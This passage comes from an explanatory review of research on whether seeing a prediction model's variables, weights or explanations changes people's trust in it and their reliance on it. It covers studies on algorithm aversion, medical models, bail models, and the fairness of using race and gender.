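Users could also have control before the model makes any predictions. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, call this process control, and they call control over the predictions outcome control. They found that people were less averse to a model when they could choose which algorithm to train, but not when they could change which variables it used.

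Choosing the training algorithm helped, but choosing the variables did not. This is surprising if trust comes from understanding, because most people know more about which facts matter for a prediction than about the merits of different training algorithms. The result seems more consistent with people valuing control, though that doesn't explain why choosing the variables failed to help. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, a workshop version of the research, reports that giving people both process and outcome control was no more beneficial than giving them one.

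Cheng and Chouldechova also repeated the earlier test of adjustable predictions but only partly reproduced its results. Bohlen and colleagues' replication was more successful, so the effect of letting people adjust predictions is probably real, but its size may vary a lot between tasks and groups of participants.

### Curves that people saw once

The design of the bicycle study favored control over transparency in several ways. Participants saw the curves once, before they began predicting or knew that they would have to choose whether to use the model. The option to adjust was part of that choice, and those who took it could use it on all 20 predictions. The curves also described the model only in general, so anyone who wanted to know why it predicted 300 bikes for a rainy evening had to work it out from memory.

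Bohlen and colleagues also made sure that participants noticed whether they could adjust the predictions. Before choosing, each participant had to type a sentence about this and about how the bonus worked. Participants didn't have to type anything about the curves, and the researchers didn't measure whether they had studied them. Some may have clicked past the curves in a few seconds, in which case the 3.7-point difference is weak evidence of how people respond to a model they have studied and understood.

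## When the weights clash with what users believe

Showing people how a model works raised their trust in some experiments, lowered it in others and made little difference in the apartment-price experiments. These results would fit together if users trust a model more when they find its weights reasonable and less when they find them unreasonable. The two effects would then mostly cancel out in an average across both kinds of user.

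The average effect would depend on how many users approve of the weights:

average change = share who approve × their gain − share who object × their loss

Suppose seeing a model's weights raises the weight of advice by 0.10 among people who approve of them and lowers it by 0.15 among people who object. If 60% approve, the average change is 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0. If 80% approve, it is +0.05, and if 30% approve, it is −0.075. Researchers could therefore find a rise, a fall or no change, depending on the model and the participants.

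The main alternative to this idea is that people respond to being given a reason, whatever the reason is. In the diet-app experiment, empty explanations produced nearly as much trust as real ones. If people generally respond this way, absurd weights should produce about as much trust as sensible ones.

A hypothesis that allows average trust to rise, fall or stay the same is hard to refute with averages. But it does predict that users will differ more in how closely they follow a model when they can see its weights, because the weights would raise some users' trust and lower others'. In the third apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues plotted each participant's average weight of advice. The plots have similar shapes for all the displays, with somewhat more people at the high end when the weights were visible, so there is no sign that the weights split participants into two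 groups. A mild split would be hard to see, though. If the standard deviation of the weight of advice was 0.30, and half the users moved up by 0.10 while the other half moved down by 0.10, the standard deviation would grow only to about 0.32.

### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known evidence that people reject a model because of how it makes predictions comes from an image classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained badly. In the 20 training photos, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60 photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

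Twenty-seven graduate students, who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, looked at ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of each image that contributed most to the answer, and answered the questions again.

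| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as something it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students' trust rightly fell when they saw an absurd reason for the classifier's predictions. However, the study had no control group, and the students answered the same questions twice, the second time with pictures that highlighted the snow. Some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. The students had also learned in their training to look for such accidental patterns, and 17 of them distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation.

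This experiment tests only half of the hypothesis, because no participant saw a classifier with sensible reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues assert the other half in a separate example, where a neural network labels a picture of an acoustic guitar as an electric one. The explanation highlights the fretboard, which both instruments have. They argue that this explanation makes the network more trustworthy despite its mistake, because it shows the network is not behaving unreasonably. They didn't test this claim on users.

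Researchers tested whether people can choose the better of two models by noticing implausible reasons for their predictions. Both models sorted documents into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One had learned to rely on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the headers of newsgroup messages, and it classified 94.0% of the test messages correctly. The other was trained on data from which the researchers had removed many such words, and it scored 88.6%. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the model trained on the cleaned data did better, scoring 69.0% against 57.3%. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw explanations from both models side by side, and most of them chose this model, even though it had the lower test score.

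This result looks very different from that of the Airbnb study by Dinu and colleagues, where people who saw the importance of each variable in two linear models chose the better model about half the time. The results probably differ because of what the participants knew. Anyone can see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but few people know how much an extra bedroom should add to the price of a rental in New York compared with Los Angeles.

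An experiment might find no average effect because approval of the weights and objections to them cancelled out. It might also find none because most participants had no opinion about the weights, and so no belief for the weights to clash with. People from all over the United States, for example, may well have had no view on whether a bathroom in Manhattan was worth $350,000.

### Patterns that look wrong to doctors

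Doctors are more likely to have firm views about the variables in a medical model. *Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The models learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was a real pattern in the hospital records, because patients with asthma often went straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their risk of dying. But a hospital that used one of these models to decide whom to treat at home might have sent away the patients who most needed intensive care.

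The weight on asthma described past patients correctly, but it was still a good reason not to use the model for that decision. A doctor who saw only the risk scores would have had little chance of noticing the problem. The case shows why an expert might reject a model after seeing how it works, but it doesn't measure how experts' trust changes.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, cite an early study that asked experts which learned rules they preferred. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001) had a program learn rules from medical data, with and without constraints that kept the rules consistent with medical knowledge. For example, a constraint might state that a worse test result can never make a disease less likely. Experts preferred the rules learned with the constraints, which performed no worse than the others.

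Vallon and colleagues found similar patterns in modern models built with records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients to predict who would be alive ten years after treatment. Some models predicted a better chance of survival for patients with more advanced cancer than for otherwise identical patients with earlier cancer. The researchers surveyed five clinicians and listed nine variables, including age and cancer stage, that should never raise predicted survival as they increase. They then trained constrained models, in which these variables could not raise predicted survival, and unconstrained models, which had no such restriction. When trained on about 68,000 patients, both types scored 0.77 on a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

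In their experiment, six clinicians each compared two SHAP charts for each of 36 patients, one from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained model, and chose the one that seemed to show the better prediction. Each chart showed the five variables that mattered most, with the size and direction of their contributions. The clinicians didn't know how the models differed.

Clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two models' contributions were further apart (p = 0.031), and each additional unit of distance multiplied the odds of that choice by about 1.34. This fits the hypothesis, since experts could recognise and tended to prefer reasons that agreed with their knowledge. But the analysis didn't account for the same six people making all 216 choices, so the p-value probably overstates how certain the result is. The clinicians also only stated which chart they preferred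 and didn't have to decide how closely to follow a prediction.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes a study closer to ordinary medical work. Sixteen clinicians in China assessed patients with and without an AI tool. Those in kidney medicine estimated the risk of death within a year, and those in obstetrics the risk of premature birth. The tool showed how much each variable contributed to its prediction, and the researchers deliberately included cases it got wrong. In interviews, clinicians said they lost a lot of trust in the tool when the weights seemed illogical. They learned from disagreeing with it only when its reasoning was plausible.

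Among the medical evidence, these interviews come closest to what users would experience under the hypothesis. But everyone who used the tool saw both its predictions and its weights, so the study can't separate their effects. An illogical weight may often have come with a surprising prediction, and a surprising prediction can reduce trust by itself. *Trust in Prediction Models* (Ooge and Verbert, 2021) reports this effect in a pilot study of four people who looked at food price forecasts without knowing how the model worked.

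### Random reasons and the same trust

A proper test of the hypothesis would keep the predictions the same and randomly assign people to see good or bad reasons for them. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, did this with predictions about images. They asked 1,058 people on Mechanical Turk to guess the ages of people in photos. Most participants saw a model's estimate, and some also saw a map of the parts of the photo that supposedly influenced the estimate.

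There were three versions of the map. The real one mainly highlighted the eyes, the mouth and lines on the face. The second came from a faulty model that had learned to use background brightness, so it often highlighted both the face and the background. The third was random and highlighted patches near the edge of the picture. All three appeared with estimates from the same good model.

| What participants saw | Average error (years) | Rating of the explanations (1–7) |
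|---|---|---|
| Photo only | 10.0 | – |
| Photo and estimate | 8.4 | – |
| Photo, estimate and real map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Photo, estimate and faulty model's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Photo, estimate and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Chu and colleagues measured reliance as the distance between each guess and the model's estimate. None of the maps changed this distance significantly compared with showing the estimate alone, and the maps' effects didn't differ significantly from each other. This is the most direct evidence against the hypothesis, which predicts that users would lose trust in a model that appears to judge people's ages from the wallpaper.

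This evidence isn't strong enough to reject the hypothesis. Each group had only about 83 people, and the results are compatible with the random map moving guesses up to 1.48 years further from the model's estimate. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that an effect of that size could matter.

A more basic difficulty is that the hypothesis concerns reasons users find unreasonable, and most of these participants apparently didn't find the explanations unreasonable. They rated how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, and even the random map averaged 4.71 out of 7. A few participants did notice problems, including one who described the highlights as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the model had recognised faces poorly but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly correct.

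A highlighted patch of a photo is more open to interpretation than a weight. If a model subtracts $25,000 for every room in a flat, users have a specific claim to disagree with. People can also estimate age from a face, so they may have needed the model's reasons less than someone pricing a flat in an unfamiliar city.

### Why a correct weight can look wrong

Even when users do object to a weight, the weight may be right. Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat from its floor area in square feet and its number of rooms:

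price = $1,000 × area − $20,000 × rooms

Many people would take the negative weight to mean that flats with more rooms are cheaper. The model's prices for three flats show that this is a misreading:

| Area (square feet) | Rooms | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 | $540,000 |
| 900 | 4 | $820,000 |
| 1,200 | 6 | $1,080,000 |

The price rises with the number of rooms because flats with more rooms are also larger, and the extra area adds more than the extra rooms subtract. The weight on rooms is the effect of adding a room while the area stays the same. A 900-square-foot flat with five rooms instead of four would cost $800,000 instead of $820,000, which could make sense because the rooms would be smaller. If the model had to predict these three prices from the number of rooms alone, the best-fitting weight would be about +$173,000 per room.

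The eight-variable apartment model has a negative weight of this kind on the total number of rooms. Predictions published by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues imply a weight of −$25,000 per room. Yet of the ten ordinary flats on which they tested people, the six with at least four and a half rooms sold for an average of $1.63 million, and the four with three rooms or fewer for an average of about $695,000. The model counts floor area, bathrooms and bedrooms separately, so the −$25,000 is the change in the predicted price for one more room when those stay the same. An extra bedroom in the same floor area adds $65,000, because the model adds $90,000 for the bedroom and subtracts $25,000 for the room.

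Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that this weight may have put participants off, but they didn't test this. They never asked participants what they thought of individual weights, and they had no version of the eight-variable model without the odd weight. We therefore can't tell from their results whether participants were reacting to the weight or to information overload.

The weight on distance to the subway may have been a problem as well as the one on total rooms. The same published predictions imply that the model adds $100,000 for every mile between a flat and the subway, although most buyers would presumably pay more to be near a station. All the flats were within a quarter of a mile of the subway, so this weight never added more than about $23,000 to a price, but participants may not have worked that out.

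People could also have objected to what the two-variable model left out, such as the number of bedrooms, even though it was about as accurate as the eight-variable model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants might have seen the smaller model differently if they had known that adding the other six variables wouldn't make it more accurate.

When variables rise and fall together, several sets of weights can produce nearly the same predictions. The following formula has a positive weight on rooms and a lower weight on area:

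price = $5,000 + $850 × area + $10,000 × rooms

It prices the three flats at $545,000, $810,000 and $1,085,000. If a screen rounded prices to the nearest $100,000, as in the apartment experiments, both formulas would show $0.5 million, $0.8 million and $1.1 million. An experimenter could therefore show one group the weights that look wrong and another the weights that look right, while both groups see the same predictions. If the hypothesis is correct, people should follow the version with the positive weight more closely.

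A designer could use the same freedom to choose weights that users will accept. Constraining the cancer models, for example, removed the patterns that clinicians found wrong without reducing accuracy. But this works only if the users' beliefs are right. When Vallon and colleagues imposed constraints that contradicted clinical knowledge, the models became less accurate.

Two models that make similar predictions in ordinary cases can differ in unusual ones. For a 1,200-square-foot flat with only three rooms, the formula with the negative weight predicts $1,140,000 and the formula with the positive weight predicts $1,055,000. A designer who picks the formula that better matches users' beliefs should check which one is more accurate for flats like this.

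### When users change their own weights

Someone who sees a surprising weight could conclude that their own view was mistaken, but the hypothesis assumes that users judge the model against fixed beliefs.

In *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations*, Kayande, De Bruyn and colleagues (2009) argue that a decision support system (DSS), software that recommends decisions, should help close the gap between the user's mental model of a problem and the system's model. In their experiment, users moved towards the system's model when they received feedback on both how much better they could do and how to correct their decisions. Either kind of feedback alone had little effect. Users whose thinking had moved closer to the system's model also rated the system more highly.

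This supports the idea that agreeing with a model's reasoning leads people to think better of it. It also suggests that a list of weights may not be enough to make them agree. Users can see from the list that the weights conflict with their beliefs, but it gives them no evidence that the weights are right.

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) tested how displaying a model's weights affects the weights people apply themselves, in *Expl(AI)ned*, the working paper that preceded their 2023 article. They asked 607 people to decide whether to invest with borrowers who might not repay. Investors started each round with 10 units of money, and investing them would return 20 if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. They saw ten facts about each borrower, such as gender and scores for competitiveness, patience and agreeableness.

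The participants first made ten decisions on their own. They then made twenty with predictions from an AI that was right about 70% of the time. About half the participants also saw LIME bars showing how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. Finally, they all decided about the original ten borrowers again, without the AI. They never learned whether a borrower had repaid, so they couldn't check the bars against results.

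Bauer and colleagues estimated how strongly each fact influenced people's decisions at each stage. The changes in the table show how many percentage points more or less a one-standard-deviation difference in a fact affected the chance of investing.

| Fact about the borrower | Average contribution in the bars | Change while the bars were visible, compared with people who saw only predictions | Change afterwards, compared with the start |
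|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | 0.13 | +7.9 | +5.2 |
| Patience | 0.07 | +3.9 | +2.1 |
| Gender | 0.07 | +4.9 | +2.7 |
| Agreeableness | 0.03 | −4.7 | No clear change |

While the bars were on the screen, participants' own weights moved towards the model's, even where the two had clashed. Agreeableness was one of the facts that mattered most to participants at the start, but the bars showed that it had little weight in the model, and participants began to discount it. Once the bars were gone, participants still gave competitiveness, patience and gender more weight than they had at the start, but agreeableness returned to its original weight.

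Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. They suggest that people kept the lessons that supported what they already believed and dropped the one that contradicted a strong belief.

There is good evidence that the display changed people's weights, but the evidence for confirmation bias is much weaker because it comes mainly from agreeableness. The bars also showed that openness, another personality score, had little importance, and its influence did fall afterwards. Bauer and colleagues argue that people had relied on openness much less at the start, so they had a weaker belief to give up. Another explanation is that it's easier to remember that competitiveness matters a lot than that agreeableness matters little. The researchers also compared people who had initially ranked agreeableness as the most important fact with everyone else. The difference was in the direction expected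 from confirmation bias, but it could have been due to chance.

The bars also made people follow the AI less. Those who saw them overrode 27.8% of its predictions, compared with 22.6% for those who didn't. The two groups gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy, averaging 70.6% and 71.8%. People seem to have paid more attention to the facts the bars marked as important and less to the prediction itself, without lowering their opinion of the AI. Users may therefore rely on a model less after seeing its weights even if they don't find the weights unreasonable.

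The lasting changes occurred mostly among people who guessed that the AI was right at least 75% of the time. The researchers didn't randomly assign this confidence, so the people who had it may also have differed in other ways. But if people who trust a model are more willing to accept its weights, trust could be a cause as well as a result of finding the weights reasonable. The same doubt applies to the clinicians' interviews, since a doctor who already distrusts a tool may be quicker to call its weights illogical.

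## When the model uses race, gender or other contested variables

People sometimes object to a variable even when they expect it to predict well. A doctor who distrusts a model because it treats asthma as protective has a medical reason. But someone who rejects a bail model for using race may accept that race improves the predictions and still think a court shouldn't use it. In that case, seeing the variables could lower users' trust in a model no matter how accurate it is.

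### Law students and a bail model

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go free until trial. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed 47 law students a list of 37 facts about defendants. The students marked which facts a model should use and which it should leave out when predicting who would flee or commit another crime. Race and gender were the clearest choices to leave out. The facts most students wanted the model to use were prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court.

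The researchers then built a model that went against both preferences by using race and gender and ignoring jail time and missed court dates. The model was a set of if-then rules, with separate rules for African American defendants. It was right about 83% of the time on test data. Forty-one of the students each saw either these rules or one of three explanations. Each explanation was a different set of rules that agreed with the model in 97% to 99% of cases. The students said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

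| Share who would deploy the model | Race and gender appear | Race and gender don't appear |
|---|---|---|
| Jail time and missed court dates appear | 10% | 88% |
| Jail time and missed court dates don't appear | 9% (the model's actual rules) | 70% |

Whether students accepted the model depended almost entirely on whether the explanation included race and gender. When it did, they rejected the model even if the explanation also included the facts they had asked for. Each group had only about ten people, so the gap between 70% and 88% is a difference of one or two students. But the gap between the columns is far too large to be chance, and the students' written reasons were also mainly about race and gender.

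All four groups judged the same model. The students in the right-hand column would presumably have rejected it if they had seen its rules, so they trusted it because of what the explanation left out. An explanation can leave out race and still agree with the model almost every time, because other facts about a defendant carry much of the same information. This is a risk with any explanation that approximates a hidden model. A full list of a clear model's weights can't omit a variable the model uses, although a listed variable may be a proxy for one that isn't listed.

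No group saw the model's predictions without rules, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the rules raised trust among the students in the right-hand column. It also measured only stated trust. Of six other students who could explore several explanations of the model, only one trusted it.

### Which variables people call fair

People also object to many variables other than race and gender. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 196 people on Mechanical Turk whether it was fair to use ten kinds of information from COMPAS in bail decisions. None of the ten was race or gender. Almost everyone thought it fair to use a defendant's current charges (95%) and own criminal history (94%). Most thought it unfair to use education and school behaviour (71%), social life (70%), the criminal records of family and friends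 (67%) or the safety of the neighbourhood (64%), and 51% thought it unfair to use attitudes to crime. A further 380 people, recruited to resemble the US population, ranked the variables similarly but agreed with each other less.

The researchers also proposed eight considerations that might explain why people objected, including whether the information is relevant, reliable or private, whether the defendant chose it, and whether it causes crime. In a pilot survey, people gave relevance as a reason in 74% of their answers, more than any other consideration. In the main survey, a single formula used each person's ratings of the eight considerations to predict whether that person would call a variable fair, and it was right about 88% of the time. Since one formula worked for most people, they seem to weigh the considerations similarly. They disagreed more about the facts, such as whether a variable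 causes crime.

An objection that sounds moral may be partly factual. Someone who calls it unfair to use school grades to predict whether a defendant will skip bail may mean that grades are irrelevant. Evidence that grades improve the predictions would be a good answer to that objection, but not to the objection that a court shouldn't hold people's upbringing against them.

In a 2016 survey reported in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk whether it was fair to use each of nine variables to predict reoffending. They then asked whether it would be fair if the variable made the predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made Black people more likely than white people to get a high risk rating.

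| Variable | Fair | Fair if it improves accuracy | Fair if it raises Black people's risk ratings relative to white people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

When people were asked to suppose that using race improved accuracy, the share who accepted its use doubled, but most still called it unfair. When they were asked to suppose the same about gender, the share who accepted its use rose from a minority to a small majority. These shifts may overstate the effect that evidence of accuracy would have in practice, because the same people answered all three questions about each variable, and being asked again may have led some to reconsider.

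### Gendered words and biased loans

People could object to a variable and still make the same decisions. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022; final version 2024), 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone got the same AI recommendations. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "phd", and a third saw highlights on gendered words, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife". The AI made six mistakes, all of which fitted a stereotype. It labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

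People who saw the gendered words rated the AI's procedures as less fair than those who saw the job-related words (2.5 against 3.5 on a five-point scale). They also overrode the AI more often (p = 0.005). *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article by Gallaga from the University of Texas, reports an increase of 4.5 percentage points. But they overrode both correct and wrong recommendations more often. Accuracy was 59.5% with no highlights, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences could be due to chance.

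Without highlights, people mistook 41% of the female professors for teachers but only 22% of the male professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points, partly because people mistook more of the men for teachers. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap. By the standard of equal error rates, people made fairer decisions when they saw the words they objected to, though they were no better at telling good recommendations from bad.

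The choice of biographies helps explain this. Twelve of the 14 recommendations fitted a stereotype, and half of those were right. Someone who overrode all 12 out of suspicion would have corrected six mistakes and made six new ones.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations could also make outcomes less equal. The study's 350 participants predicted whether people would repay small loans on time, with help from a logistic regression that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others instead saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Some people in each group also saw bars, calculated from the model's weights, showing how much each variable contributed to the prediction.

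The bars helped people notice that the model was unfair when one bar showed gender, but not when the bias came through the applicant's university. In both versions, though, people who saw the bars approved fewer women than people who saw only the predictions. Participants who could see that gender counted against an applicant still followed the model more closely when judging women.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the bars helped people rationalise the model's decisions. The variable may also have looked odder in one task than in the other. The word "she" is plainly poor evidence that someone is a teacher. In a loan profile, gender was one bar among several, and the others may have looked like good reasons to agree with the model. The researchers had assigned gender in the artificial loan data so that it predicted late payment, so following the model's predictions for women raised accuracy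 but made the outcomes less equal.

After ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model approved women at only about two-thirds the rate of men. People who could see the gender bar then approved more women. People who saw gender without any bars didn't change their decisions significantly, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. In the university version, people also made fairer decisions when they had both the bars and information about the bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) also reports fairer decisions in a parole task when the explanations were about fairness.

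### What happens when the variable is gone

A user who finds race or gender in a list of weights may conclude that the model would be better without it. Whether it would be depends partly on which other variables the model uses. Suppose a lender has records of 100 men and 100 women, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women repaid on time. Half of the women went to a women's college, and they repaid at the same rate as the other women. Everyone else went to a mixed college. A model that uses gender predicts a 60% chance of repayment for men and 40% for women.

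If the lender deletes gender but keeps the college, the model predicts 40% for graduates of the women's college. For everyone else it predicts 53%, because 80 of those 150 people repaid. Women now average about 47% and men 53%, so a third of the original gap remains. The list of weights no longer includes gender, but it shows a 13-point penalty for attending a particular college, the kind of variable that did not alert Goyal's participants.

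Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) point out in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* that removing a variable can also hurt the people its removal was meant to protect. They cite research showing that risk tools which ignore gender overestimate how likely women are to reoffend. For example, suppose a group of defendants with the same record has equal numbers of men and women, and 40% of the men and 20% of the women would reoffend. A model that can't use gender predicts 30% for everyone in the group. A judge who detains anyone above 25% would detain all of the women, although their actual risk is below the limit.

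A similar argument applies to race. If police arrest Black men for minor offences that they overlook in white men, three earlier arrests are a weaker sign of danger for a Black defendant than for a white one. A model that includes race can adjust for this, while a race-blind model treats the two records alike. But the direction of the adjustment depends on what the model is trained to predict. If it predicts new arrests, and police keep arresting Black men more often for the same conduct, including race could raise a Black defendant's score instead of lowering it.

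The person who uses the prediction usually knows the defendant's or applicant's gender anyway. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show that when this person is biased, leaving group membership out of the prediction may not reduce disparities in the final decisions and may even increase them. In their lab experiment, predictions that took gender into account could reduce the average gender disparity.

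In 2018, however, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, trained models on many combinations of variables from two sets of data, one on reoffending and one on police stops in New York. The models whose variables most people called fair also had similar error rates for white and non-white people, but they were less accurate. In the 2016 analysis of the reoffending data, the most accurate model was right 68% of the time, but only 12% of people accepted all of its variables. A model that used only the number of prior offences was right 63% of the time, and 95% accepted it. The researchers attribute the similar error rates to the approved variables having little connection with race in these data, and they warn that the result may not hold where approved variables are substitutes for race.

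Whether a model is better without race or gender therefore depends on the data. Nyarko and colleagues suggest training it both ways and comparing how each group fares, though they note that it is unclear whether choosing a model this way is legal in the United States. Users can't tell which version is better from a list of variables. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) criticises judging a model's fairness by its inputs alone, without asking how the model uses them. Weights show how a model uses gender, but not what the scores would have been if the designer had left it out.

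### Objecting to the variable or to its effects

Many people who oppose the use of race seem to be concerned about its effects. Nyarko and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to choose between risk tools for deciding who stays in jail before trial. Among people given no further information, 90% preferred a tool that ignored race to one that used it, and 65% preferred a tool that ignored gender. Among those who first read a short passage in which experts argued that a tool that ignored race or gender would overstate the risk posed by Black or female defendants, the average preference was close to neutral. The shift was clear for race (p < 0.001) and weaker for gender (p = 0.048), and the researchers found similar shifts among 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers.

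In another part of the experiment, people learned how many defendants each tool would release. Support for using race rose with the number of Black defendants who would go free. People who learned that the tool would release fewer Black defendants answered much like people who had learned nothing, which suggests that many had already assumed it would.

These results don't show how people respond to evidence of accuracy, because the researchers deliberately left out figures on performance and public safety. Accuracy is hard to exclude entirely, though, since a tool that overstates someone's risk is inaccurate, and several people who came to favour using race said that it would improve the predictions. The results show that people's preferences can change, but the passage gave only one side of the argument, and a good reply might change them back.

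One such reply is that using race is wrong whatever the outcome. The researchers asked people which of two reasons for ignoring race or gender came closer to their own view. Three-quarters of those who had read nothing beforehand chose a version of this one, which was that courts should treat people as individuals, and that using race means deciding a Black defendant's case partly by what other Black defendants have done. Even people who chose this reason became more willing to use race after reading the passage, but their views shifted less than those of people who cared mainly about outcomes.

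As stated, this reason applies to any predictive model, because every such model scores people by what others like them have done. A defendant with three earlier arrests gets a score that depends on other people with three arrests. Someone who holds this view has to explain what makes race different. They could say that nobody chooses their race, or that courts have a long history of using it against people. The first answer would also rule out age, which 44% of people in the 2016 survey thought fair to use. The second applies more narrowly, and it doesn't depend on whether including race improves a model's predictions, or even on whether it helps Black defendants in a particular case.

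People who hold this view think race in a list of variables is reason enough to reject a model, and that the law students who refused to deploy the bail model made no mistake. Variables that stand in for race are a harder problem for them. If a model gives weight to a neighbourhood only because of who lives there, it is difficult to see why that is acceptable when using race directly is not. But nearly every fact about a person has some connection with race, so rejecting all such variables would leave a model with very little to use.

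## Whether users follow the right predictions

Someone who thinks courts should never use race can reject a bail model that uses it without considering the model's accuracy. But most people who use a sales forecast or a diagnostic tool are deciding whether to accept a particular prediction. A display of the model's variables and weights helps them only if it makes them follow good predictions more than bad ones, rather than just rely more on all predictions.

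### The broken leg

*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) discusses when an expert should overrule a statistical formula. Its example is a formula that predicts very well whether someone will go to the cinema in a given week. Anyone who learns that this person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, because the injury is decisive and too rare for the formula to take into account.

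The "broken leg" problem is the extreme case of private information. Dawes and colleagues accepted that experts could beat a formula by spotting a decisive fact that it leaves out. But they warned that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who make bail decisions with an algorithm's help. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The researchers found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to striking events.

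Private information can also be valuable in business. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues at a US car parts chain. Letting people adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The products that benefited most included those with little sales history, for which the algorithm presumably had the least data.

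People need to know whether a prediction already accounts for what they know in order to use that knowledge well. A shop manager who knows about next week's promotion should raise a forecast that ignores promotions, but should leave alone a forecast that already includes them. If she sees only the predicted number, she can't tell which kind of forecast it is.

### Averaging when one should add

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people often don't ask what the model knows. They make their own estimate and then take a weighted average of that and the model's:

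final estimate = w × model's prediction + (1 − w) × own estimate

Here w is the weight of advice. Averaging two estimates is often sensible because their errors partly cancel out. But it is a mistake to use the same w every time, whether or not one has information the model lacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this "naive advice weighting".

Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100 for each of two products and correctly handles all the facts it uses. A manager would forecast only 70 for each from the same facts. She also knows that the first product will be on promotion, which the model ignores, and that this will add 40 sales. Her forecasts are therefore 110 and 70. She averages them with the model's.

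| | Product with a promotion | Product without one |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 110 | 70 |
| Average of the two | 105 | 85 |
| Best forecast | 140 | 100 |

She follows the model too closely on the first product and not closely enough on the second. Changing w wouldn't fix this, because no average of 100 and 110 can reach 140. Her average error is 25, which is worse than the 20 she would get by copying the model both times. If she started from the model's forecast and added 40 only for the promotion, she would get both right.

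The example also shows a limit of the weight of advice as a measure. To get from her own 110 to the best answer of 140, the manager has to move away from the model's 100. If the sign is kept, her weight of advice is (140 − 110) ÷ (100 − 110), or −3. A researcher who looked only at that number would conclude that she had rejected the model's advice, although she had used all the information in the model and added the one fact it left out.

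Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea by asking people online to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions available. People did tend to average their own predictions with the algorithm's at a constant rate, which the researchers estimate increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

### A list of variables, without the weights

In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues taught people which variables the algorithm used, but not how much each one counted. This reduced prediction error by 25%, because people became better at judging when and how far to depart from the algorithm. Describing the algorithm's training data was less useful. It made people rely on the algorithm slightly more, whether or not that helped.

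People in a third experiment were told to stop averaging and to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for their private information. Error fell by 34%. The two reductions come from different experiments, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much the instruction added.

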